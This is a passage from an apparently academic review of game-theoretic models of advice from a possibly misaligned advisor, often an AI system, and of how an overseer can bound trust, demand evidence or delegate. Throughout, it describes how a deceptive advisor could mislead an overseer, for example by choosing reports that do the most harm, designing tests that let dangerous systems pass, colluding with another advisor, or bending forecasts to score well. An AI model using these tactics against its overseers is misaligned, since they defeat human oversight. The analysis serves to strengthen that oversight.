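Morris identified several conditions under which honest reporting can survive. The advisor may know the facts perfectly, in which case the overseer can treat any wrong message as proof of bad motives, or it may be able to prove later what it saw. Honest reporting is also more likely if a good advisor likes telling the truth. The problem is worst when a warning rests on expert judgement that nobody else can reconstruct, as much early concern about a new technology does.

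### Changing advice and rationing warnings

Reputation can also depend on how an advisor's message changes over time. *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don't* (Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa, 2026) models an advisor who gradually gathers evidence about an unchanging fact and recommends one of two options each period. The advisor may be unbiased, or may always favour one option or the other.

If the listener has no other information, it should follow every recommendation, however likely it thinks bias is, because even a small chance of honest advice is better than none. A listener with some evidence of its own should not always do so. An advisor who repeats the same recommendation many times seems more likely to be biased, since biased advisors never change theirs. An advisor who switches is clearly unbiased, but its evidence right after the switch must be almost evenly balanced. In the version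 that Kamijo and colleagues tested, the advisor saw three new clues per period, so its evidence at that point could favour the new recommendation by three clues at most. A listener with four clues of its own pointing the other way should ignore the new recommendation.

The experiment had 262 participants, most of them paired as advisor and listener. Listeners who had no clues of their own and faced a possibly biased human advisor followed about 75% of the recommendations, although in theory they should have followed all of them. They were less willing to follow an advisor who had just switched recommendations, or the longer the advisor had repeated the same one. When they knew the advisor was unbiased, repetition no longer put them off, but switching still did.

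People followed computer advisors somewhat more often than human ones. Kamijo and colleagues suggest from this that automated advice could ease the problem, but the participants knew exactly what rules the computers followed, including how often they made mistakes. An overseer who consults a modern AI system doesn't know this about it.

Public agencies face a related problem when they warn repeatedly about separate events. *Warning Against Recurring Risks* (Alizamir, de Véricourt and Wang, 2020) models an agency, such as the World Health Organization, that receives early information about threats and wants others to take precautions. The agency's reputation is how accurate others believe its information to be. The agency can misrepresent a current threat to protect the influence of its later warnings. It plays threats down when its reputation is low, sometimes exaggerates them when its reputation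 is high, and fully discloses what it knows only when its reputation is moderate.

Silence from an agency with a poor reputation is weak reassurance, because the agency may be withholding a warning that would do it too much damage if it proved wrong. A highly respected agency may likewise raise false alarms deliberately. How much false alarms reduce an audience's response to later warnings is an empirical question.

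### Preparing for the worst: the trust region

The models above describe what the bad advisor wants, at least in outline. Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, dropped that assumption. An advisor, which they have in mind as an AI system, knows something about which of several possible states the world is in. With a known probability α, the *alignment probability*, it reports its beliefs truthfully. Otherwise it may say anything. The overseer judges each way of using the advice by

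α × (average payoff if the advisor is truthful) + (1 − α) × (lowest average payoff any advisor could cause),

and chooses the one with the highest total.

Dworczak and Smolin proved that the best rule always amounts to choosing a *trust region*, a connected set of beliefs that the overseer will accept from the advisor. If the reported belief is inside the region, the overseer takes it at face value and combines it with its own evidence. If the report is outside, the overseer acts as if the advisor had reported the belief in the region that would lead to the best decision if the actual report were true. This belief lies on the region's boundary. With only two states, such as dangerous and safe, the region is a range of probabilities, and the overseer replaces any report outside the range with the nearer endpoint.

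The proof works with payoffs instead of beliefs. Each plan the overseer could follow gives a list of average payoffs, one for each state. By deciding how to respond to each report, the overseer in effect offers the advisor a menu of these lists, and a misaligned advisor picks the one with the lowest expected payoff given what it knows. Suppose the overseer adds a mixture of two lists from the menu. The mixture's expected payoff lies between theirs, so a misaligned advisor can't use it to do extra harm. The mixture might also suit a truthful advisor's information better. The overseer can therefore fill every gap in the menu without becoming worse off, and the filled menu translates back into a region of beliefs without breaks. The best response to an extreme report is the menu item that suits that report best, which lies on the boundary.

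The region also describes an equilibrium, at least when the number of possible signals is finite. A misaligned advisor avoids moderate reports because extreme ones do more damage, so moderate reports come only from truthful advisors and the overseer can believe them fully. Extreme reports come from both truthful and misaligned advisors, in proportions that make the belief at the region's boundary exactly right. Communication is therefore perfect for moderate signals and blocked for extreme ones, whereas in Crawford and Sobel's model an advisor with a known bias is vague across the whole range. Because the region describes an equilibrium, the overseer doesn't need to commit to the rule in advance, and it can guarantee itself as high a payoff as if it had known the misaligned advisor's strategy.

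In an example from medicine, a doctor decides whether a patient needs more tests, using an interview and an AI's reading of an X-ray. Half of all patients are sick, unnecessary tests are as bad as missed ones, and the AI's honest probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For α above one half, the lower end of the trust region is

(√((1 − α)(1 + 2α)) − (1 − α)) / 2α,

and the upper end is the same distance from 1.

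| Alignment probability | Reports taken at face value | How the doctor treats a report of 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | none | 50% |
| 0.6 | 45% to 55% | 55% |
| 0.75 | 36% to 64% | 64% |
| 0.9 | 24% to 76% | 76% |
| 0.99 | 8% to 92% | 92% |

The figures depend on how often an honest AI would be nearly certain. If it always knew the truth, an alignment probability of 0.9 would let the doctor treat a report that the patient is certainly ill as a 90% chance of illness, instead of 76%.

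### How much alignment makes advice useful

With two possible states, the advice is worthless if the advisor's probability of being aligned, α, is one half or less. Suppose the advisor knows whether a system is dangerous, both answers are equally likely beforehand, and α is exactly one half. A misaligned advisor can reverse every answer, so each message is true half the time. If α is lower, a misaligned advisor can do the same by reversing only some answers.

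Lying is harder when there are more possible states. Suppose a plant has one fault, equally likely to be in any of ten places, and the advisor knows where it is but has an alignment probability of only 0.2. A misaligned advisor has to spread its lies over the nine wrong places. When the advisor names a place, the fault is there with probability 0.2, compared with 0.089 for each of the others, so it makes sense for the overseer to look there first. Dworczak and Smolin proved that with N states the required alignment probability can be as low as 1/N, depending on the advisor's information, and is never above one half if every piece of information would help the overseer.

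An overseer that can only stop or proceed, and has no private evidence, can't take advantage of this. Dworczak and Smolin showed that it should either obey every message or ignore them all. To find the threshold, take stopping as the first action and proceeding as the second. Let G be the average gain from proceeding instead of stopping, counting only the cases where the advisor's information favours proceeding and putting zero for the rest. Let L be the average loss from proceeding, counted the same way over the cases where the information favours stopping. (This L is different from the loss in a disaster, for which the letter stood earlier.) The overseer should follow the advisor if α is above

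max(L, G)/(L + G).

Suppose L = 1 and G = 4. Without advice, the overseer does best to proceed every time, which gives an average payoff of 4 − 1 = 3. If it follows the advice of a truthful advisor, it gets 4, because it proceeds only when it should. A misaligned advisor can make it proceed only when it shouldn't, which gives −1. Following the advice therefore guarantees 4α − (1 − α) = 5α − 1, which is more than 3 only if α is above 0.8.

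The alignment threshold rises as the default becomes right in more cases. Suppose a disaster costs 100 units, stopping costs 10, and the advisor knows whether the system is dangerous. If 5% of systems are dangerous, G is 9.5 and L is 4.5, so the threshold is 0.68. If only 1% are, G is 9.9 and L is 0.9, and the threshold rises to 0.92. The threshold is higher because a misaligned advisor can do a lot of harm by talking the overseer out of a default that is usually right, while a truthful one can improve on it only slightly.

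### When an AI reports near-certain catastrophe

A trust region reduces the effect of an extreme warning without cancelling it. In the medical example with an alignment probability of 0.9, the doctor treats the AI's report of 99% as 76%. That is enough to justify more tests unless the doctor's own evidence alone puts the chance of illness below 24%. Dworczak and Smolin conclude that near-certain reports should count as strong evidence that still needs corroboration. They suggest that extreme recommendations could automatically trigger further tests, a second opinion or explicit human approval, under rules the overseer sets in advance.

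Higher stakes make the overseer more willing to act on the warning. Suppose catching a real danger is worth nine times as much as correctly leaving a safe system alone, so the overseer stops the system if the probability of danger is at least 10%. The trust region hardly changes, running from 25% to 77%. But the overseer now acts on the near-certain warning unless its own evidence puts the probability of danger below about 3%. For catastrophic risks, an overseer can therefore be quite sceptical of an AI's confidence and still have good reason to stop.

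The same rule applies to confident reassurance, which an overseer might be more tempted to accept. With these higher stakes, the overseer treats a report that danger is almost impossible as a report of a 25% chance. It would proceed only if its own evidence alone put the chance of danger below about 25%.

When an overseer can only stop or proceed and has no evidence of its own, it treats an AI's report of a 99% risk like any other report above its stopping threshold. It either obeys all such reports or none of them. An overseer can give partial weight to a warning only if it has its own evidence or can choose intermediate precautions.

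### Whether worst-case reasoning is too pessimistic

A misaligned AI may not be trying to do as much harm as possible. Dworczak and Smolin acknowledge this and say they consider the worst case because the overseer cannot rule anything out. Assuming the worst can still waste information when the overseer knows something about how the advisor might be misaligned.

Suppose 5% of systems are dangerous, and the overseer stops any system with more than a 2% chance of being dangerous. The advisor knows the truth and is honest with probability 0.4. If the overseer knows that a dishonest advisor would be an alarmist who always warns, then only an honest advisor would stay silent, so silence means the system is safe. The overseer can then proceed in 38% of cases. An overseer who assumes the worst case would ignore the silence and stop every time.

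However, relying on silence is dangerous if the overseer is wrong to think the advisor is an alarmist. An enemy would stay silent exactly when the danger was real, and the probability of danger after silence would then be 7%, well above the threshold. Whether to rely on silence therefore depends on how good the evidence is about the direction of the advisor's bias. A campaigner's public commitments may be enough to establish it. The direction is harder to establish for an AI system whose aims come from a training process that its developers only partly understand, so assuming the worst is easier to defend with such a system.

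### Deciding what to tell the AI

An overseer can also limit the harm by controlling what the AI sees. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) models a designer who must decide which patients to treat. Treating a patient is worth 1 if the patient benefits and −1 if not, and not treating is worth 0. The designer knows from past data what share of patients benefit, and chooses which further attributes to show the AI. The AI then reports how these attributes relate to benefit. Its report must agree with the past data, because the designer would otherwise notice the lie.

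In the paper's opening example, 40% of patients benefit from treatment, and the AI sees a yes-or-no attribute that 40% of patients have. In the best case, the patients with the attribute are exactly those who benefit, and the AI reports this, for an average payoff of 0.4. In the worst case, the attribute still identifies exactly the patients who benefit, but the AI reports that nobody with it benefits and that two-thirds of the others do. This report is consistent with the known total of 40%, so the designer treats the 60% of patients without the attribute. None of them benefit, and the average payoff is −0.6.

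The designer can reduce this risk by showing the AI a rarer attribute. If just under 20% of patients have it, the AI can't get everyone else treated, because it would have to claim that at least half of them benefit, which would exceed the known total who benefit. The best case is now worth about 0.2 and the worst about −0.2. If the designer weights the best and worst cases by the alignment probability, it should show the common attribute when that probability is above two-thirds, the rarer one when it is between one half and two-thirds, and nothing when it is below one half.

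When a large majority of patients don't benefit, the rule is simpler. If 25% benefit and the AI sees only an attribute that separates 1% of patients from the rest, it can cause at most 1% of patients to receive a harmful treatment. Fudenberg and Liang therefore recommend attributes that isolate rare groups that might have high need. An overseer of many AI systems could similarly ask an untrusted AI to help identify a small class of unusually risky systems, without letting it influence decisions about the rest.

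In *Robust Trust*, by contrast, the overseer already knows how good the AI's information is and would never share its own private evidence. The trust region limits how far a report can move the overseer, and the choice of attributes limits how many decisions a report can affect. Fudenberg and Liang are more pessimistic in one respect, because their worst case assumes both a hostile AI and the facts that let it do the most harm.

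### What the overseer must already know

The reputation models of Sobel and Morris assume that the overseer eventually finds out whether each message was true. If a warning stops the dangerous activity, the overseer may never find out whether the warning was true. The models also assume that the overseer knows how well informed the advisor is.

The main limitation of these models is that they take the alignment probability as given. An overseer could estimate it from the advisor's record, but Sobel's argument shows why good behaviour may not carry over to larger decisions. Testing has a similar weakness if an AI system can tell that it is being tested. The alignment probability may also vary by subject, since a company could be candid about security flaws but evasive about how little it spends on safety.

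An overseer that knows only a range for the alignment probability α can use the bottom of the range in the worst-case rule, because a higher true probability never lowers the guarantee from any way of using the advice. A small error in α lowers the guarantee only slightly. In the example with L = 1 and G = 4, an overseer that follows the advice when α is 0.78 guarantees itself 2.9 instead of 3. If it believes that α is 0.95 when it is really 0.6, its guarantee falls to 2, and it would have done better not to consult the advisor at all.

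## Theory: arrangements that make warnings more credible

So far the overseer has only decided how much to believe the advisor's messages. It can often do better by changing the rules, for example by demanding evidence, punishing lies, consulting a second advisor or handing over part of the decision. These changes can make warnings more informative, but only under conditions that the overseer may not be able to guarantee.

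### Evidence that cannot be faked

Kartik credits Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981) with starting the study of advisors who can withhold information but cannot lie. Economists call their central argument *unravelling*. Suppose a company can prove how dangerous its product is and wants the overseer's estimate of the danger to be as low as possible. Danger is measured from 0 to 1, and every level is equally likely. If companies always kept quiet, the overseer would estimate 0.5, so any company with a level below 0.5 would gain by publishing its evidence. Once those companies publish, the overseer would estimate 0.75 for a company that keeps quiet, so companies between 0.5 and 0.75 publish too. The same reasoning then applies at 0.875, and so on, until only a company at level 1 has nothing to gain by publishing. The overseer therefore learns every company's level, even though the company would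 have revealed nothing through cheap talk.

The argument fails if the advisor may have no evidence, as Dye showed in 1985. A company that has run no tests is silent for an innocent reason, and this gives cover to companies with bad results. Suppose the company has evidence with probability q. It publishes any result below some level t and hides the rest. At t it must be indifferent, so t has to equal the overseer's estimate after silence:

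t = [(1 − q)/2 + q(1 − t²)/2] / (1 − qt), which gives t = (1 − √(1 − q))/q.

If half of all companies have evidence, those that have it hide the worst 41% of results. If 80% have evidence, they hide the worst 31%, and even if 99% do, they hide the worst 9%. An overseer can gain a lot by finding out whether a company ran a test, because silence about a test that took place is strong evidence of a bad result. But a company that foresees this may not run the test. An untested product counts as 0.5, the same as the average tested one, so testing costs money without raising the product's average rating.

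A company may also withhold evidence of a risk because competitors will see it. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models an AI laboratory that can publish verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. Publication helps defenders, but it also gives a competitor reason to think the laboratory is ahead, because advanced projects produce such findings more often. The competitor may then speed up its own research. An advanced laboratory loses most from this, so it withholds its findings more often than a less advanced one.

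In Ding's numerical example, 20% of evaluations find a hazard. Reporting is a burden in itself, and advanced laboratories publish only 18% of their findings, while the others publish 28%. The competitor speeds up after 61% of warnings. Every warning is true, but the probability that a silent laboratory has found a hazard is still about 16%, only slightly below the original 20%.

Rewards for reporting produce more warnings, but the competitor is also more likely to speed up after each one. In the example, a moderate reward reduces the probability of an accident, but a large one increases it. A confidential channel to defenders works better. When Ding adds a channel that gives a third less protection than a public warning, the competitor speeds up after only 8% of public warnings, and the reduction in accident risk grows more than sixfold. These gains depend on the channel not leaking to competitors.

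*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) drops Ding's assumption that nobody can doubt the evidence. Two competing laboratories each have a private warning system, and each decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. Both fear losing their place in the race, so they set their risk thresholds for acting too high, and even a compelling warning may not produce coordinated action. A laboratory that selectively discloses evidence to make the danger look worse also undermines trust in shared evidence.

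Selective publication can exaggerate a warning even when every published result is genuine. Suppose a test gives an alarming result for 80% of dangerous systems and 5% of safe ones. If the laboratory names one test in advance and publishes the result, an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 16. If it runs 20 independent tests of this kind and publishes only the alarming results, it will get at least one for nearly all dangerous systems but also for 64% of safe ones, so a report of at least one alarming result has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6.

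According to the early-warning model, a warning is most credible when the rival is almost able to verify the evidence itself. This limits how early a credible warning can come. The leading laboratory is likely to see a new danger first, when its rivals are least able to check the evidence.

### Penalties and lie detection

Most statements about risk can be faked, but faking them has consequences. Kartik's model adds a penalty for lying to Crawford and Sobel's game, and each further exaggeration adds more to the penalty than the last. The penalty may come from audits and fines, the work of falsifying records, or a dislike of lying. In equilibrium, almost every advisor exaggerates, but the overseer expects this and adjusts for it. An advisor can't gain by being the only honest one, because the overseer would discount the honest report too and underestimate the danger.

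Suppose exaggerating lowers the payoff of the alarmist with bias b = 0.12 by k times the square of the exaggeration. Pushing the overseer's response slightly higher raises the advisor's payoff by 2b per unit, while exaggerating slightly more lowers it by 2k times the current exaggeration per unit. These effects balance when the exaggeration is b/k, which is 0.12 if k is 1 and 0.03 if k is 4. The overseer can subtract this amount to recover the truth over much of the range, which it cannot do with cheap talk.

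The overseer can't tell how great a danger is when an alarmist advisor reports one near the top of the scale. An advisor who sees a danger of 0.97 can't exaggerate by 0.12 on a scale that ends at 1, so the alarmists who see the greatest dangers all make the same extreme claims. When a company plays danger down, the problem is at the bottom of the scale, where the overseer can't tell a small danger from none. Kartik shows that raising the cost of lying reduces this problem but never eliminates it.

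A fine works only if someone can discover the lie. *Lies and consequences* (Balbuzanov, 2019) gives the overseer a known chance of detecting a false claim and finds that, when interests partly coincide, the advisor may tell the whole truth even if that chance is below one half. With b = 0.12, a much lower chance is enough. Suppose the overseer believes every claim unless it detects a lie, and then sets the precaution at 0 or 1, whichever is further from the claim. An advisor who sees a danger of 0.3 could lie to get its ideal precaution of 0.42 and avoid a loss of b², or 0.0144. If the overseer caught the lie, it would set the precaution at 1 and the advisor would lose 0.58², or 0.34. Lying leaves this advisor worse off on average once the chance of detection is above about 4%, and a chance just over 6% deters every possible lie.

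The threat is less credible than these figures suggest. The overseer doesn't know what a liar saw, so the extreme response might be badly wrong. That response is rational only if the overseer believes that liars are hiding the opposite extreme, and the theory allows this belief because nobody lies in the equilibrium. The detector must also never flag a true claim, or honest advisors would face the extreme response too.

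Lie detection helps the overseer much less when the advisor wants the same decision whatever the facts. Min and Ederer (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*, study such an advisor when it can commit to a reporting rule. In the example from the start of the report, 5% of systems were dangerous, the overseer's threshold was 10%, and the advisor's best rule was to warn about every dangerous system and 47% of safe ones. If the overseer now catches 40% of false warnings, the advisor can warn about 79% of safe systems. Just as many false warnings go undetected as before, and the overseer's average loss is unchanged. The overseer gains only when it catches more than about 53% of false warnings, because the advisor is then warning about every system and cannot add more warnings to compensate. Min and Ederer also find that when the advisor's commitment is only partial, better detection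 can leave the overseer worse off.

The difference is that a detected lie in Balbuzanov's game can leave the advisor worse off than the truth would have. In Min and Ederer's game, the overseer merely learns the truth, so the advisor loses nothing by lying. A fine for detected lies can deter false warnings from an advisor without commitment power. If the overseer catches 10% of lies, a false warning succeeds 90% of the time, so the fine has to exceed nine times what a stop is worth to the advisor.

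*Cheap Talk and Lie Detection* considers an advisor who wants the strongest possible response and an overseer who can pay to check the advisor's claim. In the best equilibrium for the overseer, advisors who see the greatest dangers make precise, true claims, and some who see the smallest dangers imitate them. The overseer inspects these claims at random. Advisors who see moderate dangers make a vague claim, which the overseer never inspects. An overseer with few inspectors would therefore do best to have them check precise claims of grave danger.

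All these penalties apply to advisors who misreport what they knew. A fine for warnings that turn out wrong would also punish honest mistakes, and paying advisors for accuracy is harder when the warning itself changes the outcome.

### Consulting several advisors

When two advisors know the same fact, the overseer can check each one's report against the other's. Suppose both are alarmists, they report at the same time, and the overseer acts on the lower report. If one tells the truth, the other gains nothing by exaggerating, because the overseer will ignore the higher figure, and an alarmist doesn't want to report a figure below the truth. Both may therefore tell the truth, however large their bias. But if both exaggerate by the same amount, their reports agree, and both prefer the result to what they would get by telling the truth.

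In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) studied experts who speak in turn, so the second can go along with the first's exaggeration. They found that consulting two experts never helps if they are biased in the same direction, but always helps if their biases are opposite. Even with opposite biases, the overseer doesn't learn everything if each expert speaks only once, but it may if they can also rebut each other. A regulator that hears a company's case for release would therefore gain more from also hearing a sceptical campaigner than from hearing the company's trade association.

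An overseer can find it hard to exploit advisors' opposite biases when the dispute is over a single quantity. If the company says 0.2 and the campaigner says 0.8, the overseer knows that at least one is lying but not which one. Blume and colleagues cite Battaglini's result that full truth-telling in this case depends on the overseer holding implausible beliefs after the advisors disagree.

Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, found that biased advisors can be truthful when the decision has several dimensions. Suppose the overseer must decide how much precaution to require against cyberattacks and how much against biological weapons. The company wants less precaution against each, by the same amount, but has no bias about the split. A campaigner wants to shift effort from cyberattacks to biological weapons but has no bias about the total. The overseer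 can ask the company only about the split and the campaigner only about the total. Each then controls only the part of the decision on which it agrees with the overseer, so both can tell the truth however large their biases are.

For this to work, both advisors must be well informed, and the overseer must know the direction of each advisor's bias. The two biases must not lie along the same line. Collusion is a serious threat because the advisors can trade favours. The company could misreport the split slightly in the campaigner's favour, in return for a campaigner's report that makes the total look smaller. Each would lose very little from a small distortion on a matter where it has no bias, and would gain much more from the other's favour.

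Adding advisors can also make them less honest. In the model of Migrow and colleagues, each report has less influence when others are reporting too. Consider a case where the leader and the advisors each receive one equally good yes-or-no signal of the danger. With a single advisor, changing the report from no to yes raises the leader's estimate by 1/4. An advisor whose bias is below half that amount, 0.125, tells the truth because a lie would push the decision further than the advisor wants. With a second truthful advisor, the same lie raises the estimate by only 1/5, so the limit falls to 0.1. An advisor with a bias of 0.12 would therefore stop being honest if the leader consulted a second advisor as well.

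The second advisor's information may also overlap with what the leader already knows. Migrow and colleagues find that overlap affects the choice of advisors in much the same way as a less accurate signal. Agreement between advisors who relied on the same test is therefore weaker evidence than it appears.

### Handing over the decision

An overseer can let a biased advisor make the decision instead of trying to make its advice honest. Dessein (2002) compared unrestricted delegation with cheap talk in Crawford and Sobel's setting and showed that the decision-maker should prefer cheap talk only when the conflict of interest is large.

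If the overseer delegates the decision and b = 0.12, the advisor always chooses a precaution 0.12 above the danger. The overseer's average squared error is then 0.12², or 0.0144, compared with about 0.035 under cheap talk. The advisor's bias does some harm under delegation, but the decision reflects detail that cheap talk can't convey. In this version of the model, delegation is better than cheap talk whenever cheap talk conveys any information, and better than ignoring the advisor when the bias is below about 0.29.

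The overseer can do better still by setting a maximum level of precaution, c. The advisor then gets its way when the danger is below c − b and chooses c otherwise. The overseer's average loss is

(c − b)b² + [b³ + (1 − c)³]/3.

The average loss is smallest when (1 − c)² = b², so the best cap is 1 − b, or 0.88. The advisor chooses this cap whenever the danger is between 0.76 and 1. Since 0.88 is the midpoint of that range, the overseer would choose it too if it knew only that the danger was in that range. The average loss falls to b² − 4b³/3, or about 0.0121.

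| Arrangement (b = 0.12) | Overseer's average loss | Advisor's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.083 | 0.098 |
| Cheap talk | 0.035 | 0.050 |
| Full delegation | 0.0144 | 0 |
| Delegation capped at 0.88 | 0.0121 | 0.0046 |

Both parties prefer either form of delegation to cheap talk. But delegation works only if the overseer keeps its promise not to interfere. If the advisor chooses 0.5, the overseer can infer that the danger is 0.38 and will be tempted to lower the precaution. An advisor who expects this will choose a higher precaution, and the choice becomes cheap talk again. Kartik found that asking for advice can be better than delegating, however large the conflict of interest, unless the penalties for lying are very small.

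The case for delegation is much weaker if the delegate may be hostile, meaning that it wants to make the overseer's error as large as possible. Given a free choice between 0 and 1, a hostile delegate would choose 1 when the danger is low and 0 when it is high, for an average loss of 0.58. Full delegation is then better than ignoring the delegate only if the overseer is at least 88% sure that the delegate is biased rather than hostile. If the overseer is only 80% sure, the expected loss from full delegation is 0.128, compared with 0.083 from taking no advice.

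The overseer can respond by setting a floor as well as a cap, since the limits now have to prevent too little precaution as well as too much. At 80%, the best range centred on 0.5 runs from about 0.34 to 0.66 and reduces the expected loss to 0.062. These limits are much tighter than the ones that suit a merely biased advisor. As with the trust region for reports, the overseer keeps the delegate useful by giving up its help in extreme cases.

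In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask when a person should delegate decisions to an AI if they are uncertain about both its values and its beliefs. They find that the AI must be almost perfectly aligned for the person to be willing to delegate every possible decision. Delegating a particular kind of decision can make sense even if the AI is much less aligned, as long as it knows sufficiently more than the person.

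In one example, a box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, and Alice earns 2 on average by always opening it. Bob can rule out one of the wrong values before deciding. If he shared her preferences, delegating to him would earn her 2.33 on average. But he values every outcome either 4 higher or 3 lower than she does, with equal probability, so delegating earns her only 1.92 on average and she should decide for herself.

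Herrmann and colleagues add that delegating can be worthwhile even when the agent tries to minimize your payoff, if its worst option is better for you than your own best option. That could happen with an AI that has options humans lack, but the overseer would have to know that none of those options is disastrous. A more capable AI may also have far worse options than a human does, and a hostile one would choose them.

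### Noisy channels and mediators

Making communication less reliable can sometimes make it more informative. Blume and colleagues illustrate this with a messenger pigeon, an example based on an idea from the economist Roger Myerson. In the version below, the danger is equally likely to be real or absent. The first number in each cell is the advisor's payoff and the second is the overseer's.

| | Stop completely | Go ahead | Take limited precautions |
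|---|---|---|---|
| Danger is real | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Danger is absent | 1, 0 | −1, 3 | 2, 2 |

With a reliable channel, the advisor can't influence the decision. If it warned only of real dangers, the overseer would know from its silence that there was no danger and would go ahead. The advisor would then get −1, so it would rather raise a false alarm and get 1. The overseer therefore ignores all messages and takes limited precautions, and each party gets 2.

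Now suppose the advisor can warn only by sending a pigeon, which gets lost half the time. The advisor sends the pigeon when the danger is real and not otherwise. If the pigeon arrives, the overseer knows the danger is real and stops. If no pigeon arrives, the chance that there is no danger is only two-thirds, because the pigeon may have got lost. The overseer then does equally well by going ahead or by taking limited precautions, so it can choose the precautions. The advisor no longer needs to raise a false alarm to avoid its worst outcome, and the average payoff of both parties rises to 2.25.

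The advisor must not be able to control the noise. An advisor that saw a real danger would want to send ten pigeons, but if it could, silence would again almost prove safety and the false alarms would return. The overseer must also be unable to find out whether a pigeon was lost.

In Crawford and Sobel's model, a neutral mediator can add the noise. Goltsman and colleagues calculated that the best possible mediator leaves the overseer with an average loss of b(1 − b)/3. Blume and colleagues report that for biases below 0.25, a simple channel that sometimes replaces the advisor's message with a random one does equally well. With b = 0.12, mediation barely improves on direct talk. With b = 0.2, it reduces the loss from 0.061 to 0.053, but full delegation would reduce it to 0.04. A mediator is therefore most useful to an overseer who can't delegate the decision, perhaps because the law forbids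 it.

Survey researchers use a related method, randomized response, to ask about sensitive subjects such as theft from an employer. Each employee rolls a die in private, says yes on a six and otherwise answers truthfully. A yes doesn't incriminate anyone, but if 30% of the staff say yes, the researcher can infer that the true share is about 16%. An overseer could ask a company's staff about concealed safety problems in the same way. Unlike the pigeon's sender, though, the employees control the message that arrives, so the method works only if they at least slightly prefer to follow the instructions.

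### Committing to a reporting rule

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, asked which reporting rule an advisor would choose if it could commit to one in advance. Such an advisor can sway the overseer's decision without lying, by choosing what a test will detect.

Suppose a company wants to release as many systems as possible, and the overseer will allow a release only if the probability of danger is at most 10%. Of 1,200 systems, 300 are dangerous, so without a test the overseer would stop them all. A perfect test would let the company release the 900 safe ones. The company instead designs a test that passes every safe system and also 100 of the dangerous ones. Exactly 10% of the 1,000 systems that pass are dangerous, so the overseer allows their release.

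The overseer is no better off than with no test, even though it knows how the test works and sees every result, as with the advisor that warned about 47% of safe systems. Stopping a system causes a tenth of the loss of a disaster, so the overseer's total loss equals 120 disasters with or without the test, compared with 30 for a perfect test. The overseer's main protection is to choose the test, or at least to set the share of dangerous systems that the test must catch.

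An advisor who reports on many related facts at once may have to reveal more. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, calculated how much a human can gain from such an advisor. In their model, an AI knows whether each of n facts has the value 0 or 1. The human guesses every value and scores a point for each correct guess. The AI wants as many guesses of 1 as possible, like an alarmist who wants every system labelled dangerous. It commits to the signalling rule that is best for itself, and the human knows the rule.

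Yachbes and Tardos proved that the human's expected score is at most 1.5 times what it would be without the AI. Their proof also shows that the AI's signals can remove at most half of the errors the human would otherwise make. If the facts are independent, the signals remove none, because the AI can treat each fact like the company's test. When the facts are related, a signal that misleads the human about one may reveal the truth about another. In an example with six related facts, the human gets 3.1 right on average without the AI and 3.9 with it.

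The proof starts from the total that the two parties can earn. When a fact is 1, a guess of 1 gives each of them a point and a guess of 0 gives neither a point. When a fact is 0, exactly one of them gets a point, whatever the guess. Their combined score is therefore capped, so the more the AI is sure to earn, the less is left for the human. The AI can always secure a certain amount by drawing a second, random set of facts and telling the human that the truth is one of the two sets, without saying which. For any fact where the sets differ, the human then thinks 0 and 1 are equally likely and may as well guess 1. The AI's best rule must earn it at least as much as this strategy, which limits the human's score.

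Even these gains depend on the AI keeping to its rule and the human understanding it. Competition between AIs may do better. Collina and colleagues (2025), cited by Yachbes and Tardos, study a person who consults several AIs, each misaligned in a different way. If a weighted average of the AIs' preferences comes close to the person's own, competition between them can in equilibrium serve the person about as well as a perfectly aligned AI would. If all the AIs lean the same way, no such average exists, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

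## Theory: paying for accurate warnings when the warning changes the outcome

An overseer who will eventually see what happens could pay the advisor according to how accurate its forecast turns out to be. This works well when the forecast can't change the outcome, as with tomorrow's weather. But an overseer asks about a dangerous activity in order to act on the answer, which can change the outcome. Paying for accuracy can then make the advice worse, even if the advisor has no other interest in the decision.

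### Scores that reward honesty

A *scoring rule* fixes in advance what the advisor earns or loses for each combination of forecast and outcome. Under the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, the advisor reports a probability f of an incident. It pays a penalty of (1 − f)² if the incident happens and f² if it doesn't. If the advisor believes the probability is p, its expected penalty is

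p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (p − f)² + p(1 − p).

The advisor's report doesn't affect the second term, and the first is smallest when f = p, so an honest report minimizes the expected penalty. Economists call a rule with this property *proper*. If p is 0.3, the expected penalty is 0.21 for an honest report, 0.25 for a report of 0.5, and 0.30 for a report of 0.

The second term, p(1 − p), measures how unpredictable the event is. It is largest when p is one half and falls to zero when the event is certain or impossible. An advisor whose forecast influences the event can also reduce this term by making the event more predictable.

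### Warnings that defeat or fulfil themselves

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a Covid-19 forecast. Suppose the authorities impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of a surge is above one half, and a surge happens if and only if they don't. Every forecast is then wrong, because a high one prevents the surge and a low one allows it.

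Scoring forecasts for accuracy distorts them when they change the outcome. Suppose an overseer stops an activity whenever the reported danger is above 10%, and stopping always prevents the incident. Under a squared-error penalty, an advisor that honestly reports a 60% danger is penalized 0.36, because the overseer stops the activity and nothing happens. A report of just over 10% would also make the overseer stop, but the penalty would be only about 0.01. An advisor that sees a 5% danger also does better by reporting just over 10%, because its expected penalty for an honest report is 0.0475. The same report is best for any advisor that sees a danger above about 1%. The overseer then stops nearly everything and can't tell a slight danger from a grave one.

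Other forecasts are self-fulfilling. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a newspaper publishes an AI's forecast of a bank run, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. Given the formula for how readers react, three forecasts would be accurate once published: 10%, 60% and 90%. But none of them earns the best Brier score. The AI scores best by announcing that a run is certain, which makes a run 94.6% likely and gives an expected penalty of 0.054, compared with 0.09 for the accurate forecast of 10%.

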